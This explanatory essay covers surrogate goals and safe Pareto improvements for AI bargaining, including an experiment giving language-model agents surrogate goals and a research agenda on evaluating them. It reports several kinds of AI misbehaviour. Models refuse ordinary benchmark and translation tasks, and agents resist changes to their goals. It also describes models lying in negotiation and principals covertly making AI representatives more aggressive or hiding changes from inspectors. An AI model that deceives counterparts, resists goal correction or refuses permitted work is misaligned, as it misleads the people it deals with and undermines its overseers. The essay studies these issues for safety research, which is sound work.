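### An agent that really cares

AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will tend to protect their goals, because a system with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. This suggests that an agent will keep a surrogate goal after adopting it, but also that agents will normally be reluctant to adopt one. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a desire for revenge and reveals it to an opponent to deter an attack. When others can see an agent's goals and respond to them, the agent may benefit from changing them. This is why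 adopting a surrogate goal can help an agent, but it might also give the agent a reason to change that goal later.

An agent that hates the fire has no reason, by its own values, to delete the surrogate goal unless the goal attracts extra threats. If it keeps the goal, it expects to lose $195 per threat, because it counts a fire as a $300 loss. If it deletes the goal, Alice goes back to threatening advertisements, and it still expects to lose $195 per threat.

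But the agent could replace the goal with another surrogate, such as stopping Alice from shredding her banknotes. Because it does not mind shredding yet, it would expect to lose only $105 per threat by its present standards. Baumann acknowledges that a modified agent may want to do this. A single replacement would not hurt Bob, since shredding is as harmless to him as burning. But the agent would then have the same reason to replace its hatred of shredding. If Alice could not keep track of its current surrogate, she might return to the advertisements.

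Baumann proposes that the agent commit to keeping its new values, perhaps by caring about them for their own sake, but he admits that it is unclear how to do this. Making the agent unable to change its goals could be a mistake if it later discovered a good reason to change them.

His idea of a dormant goal, which takes effect only when somebody makes a threat, may help here too. He sees no reason for an agent that still has only its original goals to remove it. Once Alice had made her threat, the agent's incentives would depend on whether she could still withdraw it. If she had committed herself to carrying it out, deleting the goal would make the agent refuse to pay and lead to the fire, which it now hates. If she could still back down, the agent would have a reason to delete the goal, because doing so might persuade her to back down. A dormant goal therefore seems more stable against threateners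 who cannot back down.

A lock on the agent's own goals might not apply to the agents it builds, so it would have to cover them too. Such locks can also prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda describes a case in which developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. The approval requirement would, however, help preserve a surrogate goal built in from the beginning.

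### What a real goal costs when nobody is making threats

Some of the effort that an agent puts into preventing ordinary fires may be useful. Baumann says an agent could spend a little on its surrogate goal to show that the goal is real. With the earlier figures, the goal saves Bob $90 per threat. If the agent spent $10 a month on showing that the goal is real, it would have to face at least two threats a year to justify the expense. If Bob rarely faced threats, he would do better to let Alice inspect the agent.

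An agent could also defeat the surrogate's purpose by protecting it too eagerly. If the agent got a law passed against burning money, Alice would go back to threatening to run advertisements, because burning money would now get her into trouble. The agent should not protect the surrogate any better than it protects Bob's business.

### Kovařík's caravan

DiGiovanni's agenda cites an objection by the AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík, who asks how people will behave once they know that surrogate goals exist. Kovařík starts with a case where he thinks SPIs would work perfectly. The principals have already sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them. Then a fairy nobody had heard of offers the principals a contract that will replace some of the bad outcomes with better ones. Nobody has changed their plans in anticipation, so signing can only help. If the principals know about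 surrogate goals in advance, however, they may choose their representatives knowing that conflict has become less dangerous.

In Kovařík's example, a merchant sends out a caravan with goods worth $10. Bandits can ambush it and demand a share. Each side needs $1 for food. If the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest. If it resists, the fight destroys the goods and people on both sides get hurt. The bandits could also raid unarmed, with the caravan responding as it would to an armed raid. These payoffs follow from the story, with the merchant's first:

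| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Switching to unarmed raids leaves the bandits worse off, although it looks like an SPI because an unarmed raid is better for both sides than an armed one, whatever the caravan does. If the bandits come unarmed, the merchant gets 9 by telling the caravan to resist and only 4 by telling it to give in. So the merchant orders resistance, and the bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they got when caravans gave in to armed raids. Bringing weapons again wouldn't help, because the bandits would get −2 against a caravan that resists.

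The bandits could also leave the caravan alone and forage, for a payoff of 0, or take up farming, for a payoff of 1. Few people would mind if they became farmers. But Kovařík points out that the demands might instead come from rangers who keep the forest free of monsters. If the rangers gave up their work, the route would become unprofitable and the merchant would stop trading. The merchant would then get 0 and the rangers 1, down from 3 each.

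Kovařík's main point is that the outcome depends on the wider setting:

| Setting | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Two rational players meet once | The merchant orders resistance and the bandits take up farming |
| Many merchants and gangs meet at random, and successful strategies spread | Unarmed raids spread first, then resistance, and then the bandits give up |
| The same players meet again and again without end | Many results are possible, including caravans that give in to unarmed raids because the bandits would otherwise bring back their weapons |
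| The bandits commit first, or the merchant can see what they plan to do | The bandits stay armed, so the caravan gives in and they get 3 |

The merchant's tougher instructions may be impossible to detect. A principal could tell an AI representative to make itself more aggressive and leave no trace of the change. The principal might also gradually come to favour tougher representatives without realising it. Kovařík adds that if principals choose representatives partly at random and keep those that do well, aggressive ones will become more common even if no one intends it.

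### Kovařík's other objections

Kovařík regards several other problems as special cases of this one or closely related to it. One is that a player might put resources into protecting the surrogate when nobody is making threats, for instance by campaigning for a ban on water guns. He suggests that a better design might avoid this, such as one where the representatives act normally and the principals agree to replace dangerous actions with safer ones. Another is that a player who expects many disputes might refuse a good SPI, hoping to be offered a better one next time. And if SPIs make one side worse off, as they do the bandits, the other side might have to compensate it, though he leaves the details open.

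He also raises the SPI selection problem and points out that the players still have to choose between outcomes that no SPI can improve. Private information makes agreement harder because a player doesn't know which proposals would be an improvement for the other.

If SPIs work, we would expect people to use them already. Kovařík wonders whether this happens when, for example, a shouting match does not turn into a fistfight, but he notes that fear of the police could also explain this. Companies that agreed to avoid costly competition would often break antitrust law, and people may not want to admit that they are dealing in blackmail. DiGiovanni's agenda gives two historical precedents: single combat and "counting coup", a custom in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. DiGiovanni plans to discuss important differences between these customs and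 SPIs.

Kovařík thinks SPIs will probably be a new description of methods that people already use informally, with similar benefits and limits. He puts the chance at 75%, which he calls a wild guess. He still considers SPIs worth studying, because AI systems may be better than people at making credible commitments and showing each other how they work.

### Oesterheld's replies

Oesterheld replied that he and Baumann had acknowledged the main objection in their work, although he conceded that his paper with Conitzer gave it little space. He agreed that it can be a serious problem. If he planned to hand his resources to an AI in twenty years, knowing that he would use surrogate goals might change many of his decisions before then.

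But he does not think the necessary conditions are especially unrealistic. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals will guide all its later decisions. An SPI could also apply to an isolated dispute. When the representative makes all the decisions, it only has to act as it would in a world without SPIs.

In his example, two people send lawyers to settle a dispute. Each client signs a contract to pay the lawyer only according to the payoffs in the new game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about the surrogate. A client might even beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would earn more by ignoring the plea.

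Clients who know about the SPI could still respond by hiring tougher lawyers. Oesterheld doubts this would be easy, since many people use their regular lawyer and it is hard to judge how tough a lawyer is. Kovařík suspects people are better at picking tough lawyers than they realise. He accepts that an SPI is more likely to work in a dispute unlike any the parties have faced before, because nobody will have had much chance to choose representatives for it.

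Oesterheld regards the remaining disagreements over what to bargain for as limitations of SPIs rather than objections to them. He compares SPIs to a smallpox vaccine, which is useful even though it does not cure cancer. He also asked what it would mean for SPIs to be nothing new. Kovařík answered that he did not think SPIs were irrelevant to AI systems, but he doubted they would transform human society, because people find it hard to make the necessary commitments.

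### Two promises that sound the same

Another researcher argued in the discussion that the caravan does not need the bandits' agreement. It could commit to treating toy guns like real ones, so that anyone hit by a toy dart would lie down and play dead until the robbery was over. If the bandits ignored the offer and brought real guns, the caravan would be no worse off. The researcher thought that any AI that would toughen its responses after making this commitment was badly designed.

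The two had different commitments in mind. Kovařík's caravan promises to respond to unarmed raids as it does to armed ones. It can keep this promise by resisting both. If a share ε of the bandits who attack are still armed, a caravan that always resists gets an average payoff of 9(1 − ε) − 2ε, and one that always gives in gets 4(1 − ε) + 3ε. Resisting has the higher average payoff as long as fewer than half the attackers are armed.

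The other researcher's caravan first works out how it would respond if only armed raids were possible, and then responds to unarmed raids in the same way. This promise means the caravan cannot start resisting just because the bandits are unarmed. The bandits should accept only this kind of promise, and Kovařík agreed.

He still did not know how anyone could make this promise. If unarmed raids had never been possible, history might have been very different, and it may be unclear what the merchant would have done, or even who the merchant would have been. He thought the promise was more realistic for an AI system far more powerful than its rivals. The dispute is therefore about whether the bandits can learn how the caravan would have behaved in a world without unarmed raids. A caravan can build a reputation for accepting unarmed raids, but this does not show that its willingness to resist has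 stayed the same.

### When safety makes people bolder

The bandits' problem resembles moral hazard, where insured people take more risks. Suppose each parliament in the Demand Game can choose either a hawkish commission, which always tries to take the desert, or a cautious one, which never does. The table shows the countries' real payoffs before and after they adopt the SPI with unarmed leaders.

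| | Hawkish | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawkish** | −3, −3 → 1, 1 | 2, 0 → 2, 0 |
| **Cautious** | 0, 2 → 0, 2 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |

The SPI makes a hawkish commission the better choice whatever the other side sends. Before it, a parliament that expected to face hawks would do better to send a cautious commission. Both parliaments will therefore now choose hawks, and each country will get 1. This is far better than war, but a country that would have won the desert by default would have got 2 without the SPI, so the SPI is no longer safe for it. If either hawkish commission later dealt with a country that had not adopted the SPI, it would also be more likely to start a war.

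The proof that the SPI is safe compares two sets of instructions given to the same representatives. It doesn't rule out that a parliament would prefer to combine the new instructions with a tougher commission. DiGiovanni describes a closely related problem, that an SPI may be better than the default without being better than every other option. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for SPIs.

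The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda discusses two conditions that would rule out such boldness. A party satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Suppose a party demands 60% whether or not the other side refuses, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. It satisfies the first condition but violates the second.

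The merchant does the same. The caravan would have resisted even if these particular bandits had come armed, so the bandits do better by coming unarmed than by refusing. But the merchant ordered resistance only because unarmed raids were likely. Participation independence can therefore give both sides a reason to join an SPI and still leave one of them worse off than if nobody had invented it. The agenda leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary and calls the argument for it less clear. In the caravan's case, at least, that condition seems to be what protects the bandits.

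An agent that acquires a genuine surrogate goal before anyone decides what to demand has no reason to become bolder, because a failed bargain is as bad for it as before. If the agent settles its demands first and adds the goal later, it sets them knowing that a failed bargain will do it little harm. DiGiovanni cites Oesterheld's advice to adopt surrogate goals before considering other commitments. The agenda also includes the question of whether an AI developer could reassure others by giving its AI a surrogate goal and leaving all the bargaining to the AI, so that others would only have to verify the goal.

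This would work best if the developer chose the AI before knowing about the surrogate goal, or could not judge how stubborn the AI was. Otherwise the developer could choose a naturally stubborn model, give it a genuine surrogate goal and never interfere again. Comparing the model's responses to ordinary threats with those of the developer's earlier models might reveal this, but inspecting the goal would not.

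Repeated dealings can also restrain boldness, since the bandits can bring back their weapons if caravans start resisting. This works only if the bandits notice the change and the merchant values future trade. The reply is weakest where many principals keep replacing their agents and copying the most successful ones, because a principal who refuses to choose tougher agents may lose out to those who do.

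A party may also refuse an SPI to show how aggressive it is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes a 2026 post that treats this as a separate obstacle, alongside higher demands and disagreement over which SPI to use. A country that wanted a fearsome reputation might reject unarmed leaders even if its opponent had promised not to demand more than before.

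## Surrogate goals in language-model agents

Bob needs an agent that actually responds to a threat to burn banknotes as it would to a threat to attack his business. In their April 2026 paper, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such agents from language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They wanted each agent to give in to a threat to burn banknotes exactly as often as it would have given in to the matching harmful threat, and otherwise to behave as before.

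### Four ways to build the agent

The simplest way to give a language model a surrogate goal is to prompt it with an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to treat a threat to burn $1,000 like a threat to spend $1,000 on hurting the user. The prompt also includes short labelled examples. For instance, threatening to burn one's savings counts as a surrogate threat, but threatening to spend them on ice cream does not.

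The second method splits the task into three requests, and a short program passes the results from one to the next:

1. **Detect.** The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. **Translate.** If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the person makes an ordinary threat that costs them the same amount. It leaves everything else alone, including any sign that the person may be bluffing.
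3. **Respond.** The model reads the rewritten text and decides whether to give in. If it detected no surrogate threat, it reads the original text instead.

In one example, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless the publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. After translation, the author threatens to leave for another publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000.

Each request starts with a fresh context, so the model that responds receives no information about the fire. If detection and translation work perfectly, it receives only an ordinary threat, so it must give in as often as it would to any other ordinary threat. In a single long context, the model could infer that the fire would not hurt its user and might refuse more often. Talk of surrogate goals in that context might also make it answer in the style of a game theory text.

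The third method uses the same three steps but improves the translator by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of the desired output. Oesterheld and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 71 pairs of burning threats and ordinary threats, and kept 30 pairs for testing.

The fourth method fine-tunes the agent's whole response. Ideally, the researchers would have trained the model to give in to each burning threat with the same probability as the original model gave in to the corresponding ordinary threat. But OpenAI's training service accepted only sample answers. The researchers also wanted the model to reason in writing before deciding, and it can reason in too many ways to calculate the exact probability of each decision.

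They therefore collected the model's answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching burning threats. Those answers never mention fires, so the model learned to respond to a burning threat by reasoning about, say, damaging rumours. This worked surprisingly well, though it could easily have confused the model.

They also tried training GPT-3.5 on answers from the stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 gives in to threats at different rates than GPT-3.5, so they discarded surplus answers until the proportions matched. GPT-3.5 still learned better from its own answers.

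### The test scenarios

GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios. People reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a restaurant owner called David declines to buy an expensive listing from a fraudulent business directory, and the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him unless he pays. In a second version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

Each scenario also has a control version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The control is needed because a model that gives in to any threat would also give in to threats of fire, even without a surrogate goal.

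This control was necessary because, in early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contains very few truly pointless threats. Even someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread probably knows that the other person would mind.

Some other models seemed never to give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial because they would have ignored fires and rumours alike. The researchers therefore told every model to act rationally for its user, to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore silly ones. The experiments measure how well each method reproduces this instructed behaviour, which may differ from how the models would respond to threats without these instructions.

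### Measuring the match

The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat. For each scenario, they compared the rate at which the original model gave in to the ordinary threat with the rate at which the modified model gave in to the burning threat. They squared the difference and averaged the results over all scenarios.

Comparing only overall rates would miss differences in individual scenarios. A model that always gives in to half of the threats and never to the others has the same overall rate as a model that decides by tossing a coin, but their rates in each scenario differ by 50 percentage points, a squared difference of 0.25.

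Chance also makes two identical models look different. If both give in exactly half the time, their counts will rarely match over 20 answers. The average squared difference from chance alone is 0.025, as large as that from a real gap of 16 percentage points. The researchers correct for this by calculating

(x̄ − ȳ)² − s²ₓ/20 − s²ᵧ/20,

where x̄ and ȳ are the two observed rates and s²ₓ and s²ᵧ measure how much the individual answers vary. This estimate is right on average, but it can be negative. If both models give in 10 times out of 20, for example, it comes to about −0.026. A negative estimate means that the test found no difference beyond what chance would produce.

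A true average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. It could also come from a difference of 32 points in one scenario and none in the other 100, so a low average does not rule out an occasional large error.

### What worked

Fine-tuning the whole response gave the closest match, the three steps came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The last column shows how much behaviour changed in a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it.

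| Method | Match between burning and ordinary threats | Responses to ordinary threats | Change when burning is not a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned response | Closest | No detectable change | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | No detectable change | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Changed | A little over 5 points |
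| Prompt, answer only | Much worse | Changed | Over 10 points |

The simple prompt may have done badly partly because its instructions conflict. The general instructions tell the model to ignore any threat that does not harm the user, such as a threat to waste one's own resources. The surrogate-goal prompt then adds an exception that is meant to take priority. With the three steps, the model does not have to reconcile these instructions when it responds, because it is given only a threat that really would harm the user.

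The 1,216 other scenarios test whether an agent would start protecting banknotes for their own sake. Some are deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire that is "threatening" a house full of cash. The three steps did best here because the model handles the text as usual unless it detects a surrogate threat. In this test, the fine-tuned models also received the surrogate-goal prompt, so the prompt may have caused some of their 9-point change. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a change of more than 10 points unacceptable for most purposes.

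With either fine-tuning or the three steps, the models did not give in to pointless threats more often. The results of the simple prompt varied by model.

The researchers also checked whether the methods harmed the models' general abilities, using standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Fine-tuning and the three steps had little or no effect on the scores. With the simple prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, apparently because it refused to answer more questions, while GPT-4, which is about as capable, did not lose any points.

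A test of truthfulness gave similar results, with lower scores only under the simple prompt and only for a few models. Another test measured whether the models agreed with statements about subjects such as seeking power or cooperating with other AI systems. Their opinions barely changed, but the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often. Because of refusals, only 197 of about 2,200 statements could be compared, so this is weak evidence that surrogate goals do not change a model's other values.

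Refusals also caused the biggest gap in the main results. The three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because GPT-3.5 so often declined to translate threats. Translation here means replacing a harmless threat with a harmful one, which may look like a request that developers train models to refuse.

GPT-3.5 was also the only model the researchers fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can therefore be compared with the three steps only across different models or on one model with nearly half its data missing. The evidence that both methods beat the simple prompt is stronger. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three steps overall because that method has the fewest side effects.

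### How close a match Bob would need

Even a mismatch of 3 percentage points could matter to Bob. If his agent gives in to the burning threat 67% of the time instead of 70%, Alice does better by threatening advertisements. If it gives in 73% of the time, threatening him becomes more profitable for Alice.

The squared difference does not distinguish between these errors, although the first makes the surrogate goal useless against a well-informed threatener. A developer could correct a shortfall by making the surrogate threat easier to carry out, but would have to measure the error for many kinds of threat, since it may vary between them.

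### What the experiments leave out

The agents answered a single message and could only give in or refuse. Bob's real agent might instead make a counter-offer, call the police or ask for more time. The program would then need another step to turn a reply to the imagined threat into a sensible reply to the real one.

The scenarios also make translation easier than it would often be in practice. Before the company threatens anything, the text about David mentions what it would cost the company to spread rumours, so the translator can easily guess which threat the fire replaces. In a real dispute, the threatener might have had several ways to do harm, or might have made no threat at all if fires had not been an option.

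The experiments had no one in the role of threatener, so they cannot show whether another agent would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. They also don't show what happens when an opponent tries to fool the detector or to word a message so that the translator invents an especially frightening threat. With the three-step method, the surrogate goal exists only in the program around the model. The model that responds is never shown the surrogate threat, so it has no reason to discount it. But a principal could quietly remove the first two steps, detection and translation, so a threatener would have to inspect the whole system, not just the model.

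The models are also old. Oesterheld and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and did their fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before they published the paper. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in detecting and translating threats. Their response to the simple prompt is harder to predict, because they might follow the instructions more faithfully but also be more likely to notice that the fire is harmless.

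No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Recent work on how these models bargain looks at other questions. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, measured how often they lie and reported rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI's models had much lower rates. If an agent lies this often when negotiating, Alice should not simply believe its claim that it hates fires.

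### Two AI systems that each demand 60%

Even if developers can build agents with surrogate goals, they may not do so in time. This is the main concern of DiGiovanni's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, also from April 2026. In its example, two AI systems want the same resource, and each can bind its successor to demand 60% of it. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done. If both bind their successors during this delay, the demands total 120% and neither successor can back down.

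A more flexible commitment might not prevent this. Each system could demand 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible demand. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, an opponent that knew about this exception could make a high demand and wait for the other side to give way. Each system might therefore decide that inflexibility was safer.

An SPI could make the clash less destructive without requiring either side to demand less. One of DiGiovanni's examples is simulated conflict, in which both sides bargain as they otherwise would but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to reach a deal. Suppose a real war would destroy 40% of the resource and the winner would take the rest. The winner of a simulated war would get 100% of the resource instead of 60%, and the loser would get nothing either way.

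This works only if the commitments allow it. A successor bound to demand 60% and accept a simulated war after a clash can still use the SPI, but one bound to fight anyone who refuses its demand cannot. DiGiovanni calls this kind of mistake locking out SPIs.

### The case for working on this now

One objection is that AI systems advanced enough to fight such wars should also be clever enough to discover SPIs themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably use SPIs without special effort by today's researchers, but does not consider it overwhelmingly likely. Early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make crude commitments before anyone has thought about the alternatives. They might also give other parties a reason to refuse an SPI. If a later system inherited a commitment it could not undo, being more intelligent would not help it.

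The agenda also argues that progress in other areas may not make AI systems good at reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. Its evidence so far is anecdotal. Researchers at the Center have found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, although the models help with some tasks.

Another worry is that conflict might break out before anyone implements an SPI, even if one is still possible. The agenda gives this less weight because it is easier to persuade developers to keep SPIs possible than to persuade them to prioritize SPIs.

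The case for early work therefore depends on AI systems becoming able to make binding commitments before they or their developers understand the consequences. The 60% example shows how this could go wrong, but the agenda doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### What the Center proposes to study

One part of the agenda is to test current models for behaviour and reasoning that could rule out SPIs. The tests would look for models that:

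- recommend irreversible commitments, including when a user asks for one
- fail to suggest an SPI when it would clearly help
- misunderstand an explanation of what an SPI is
- reject an SPI because of a mistake about the other side's incentives
- treat disputed questions about SPIs as settled
- make an important decision without looking into SPIs, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The tests would progress from conversations to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents, and then to more elaborate simulations of politics and conflict. The Center would also check whether simple remedies help, such as giving a model reading material about SPIs. A separate guide, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, describes how to begin these tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure.

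In the experiments with burning money, Oesterheld and colleagues told their models which surrogate goal to adopt and measured how well the models complied. With these tests, the Center wants to find out whether a model would think of such a device unprompted, or at least avoid ruling it out.

The agenda also includes theoretical work, mostly on the conditions discussed earlier under which self-interested parties would accept an SPI. If surrogate goals turn out to work only when an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, developers would have to add them early. The Center hopes to collect examples of how AI development could rule out SPIs and turn them into a checklist for developers. It also plans to write AI companies a short argument for keeping SPIs possible where this takes little effort and requires no major changes to how they train their models.

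The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes two agents, fully credible commitments and no private information. It argues that relaxing the assumptions about credibility and information would probably not change which remedies look most promising. That may be true of SPIs as a group, but in Baumann's model, hidden costs can greatly reduce the benefit of a surrogate goal.

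The last part of the agenda is to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research. The Center is building a benchmark to test which tasks it can trust them with, such as finding errors in unpublished proofs or noticing when a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". It plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because a company could use it to train models to reason better in general. The Center is not very worried that a misaligned AI would sabotage the work, since SPIs are supposed to benefit every party, including that AI.

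### The agenda's own doubts

DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of the high-stakes bargaining situations the Center tests, and is unsure how much the Center can learn about future models from current ones. If the tests are uninformative, the Center will put more effort into the theory and preparing for automated research.

Trying to correct the models could also do harm. A model that has learned to be wary of commitments might put off those that would make an SPI possible. This is one reason the Center wants to focus on clear mistakes instead of trying to change how models bargain in general.

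The checklist may be of little use if the main danger is a race to commit first, in which everyone understands the risk but would lose too much by waiting. It may also be unnecessary if just telling developers and AI systems about SPIs would prevent most mistakes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has published a brief report on its first tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The Center also says that "very limited capacity" is holding back its whole SPI agenda. Of the eight fellows in its 2026 summer programme, one is working on SPIs and six on its other main agenda, the personalities of AI models. The Center set up a four-week online course for August 2026 to attract more people to the subject of SPIs.
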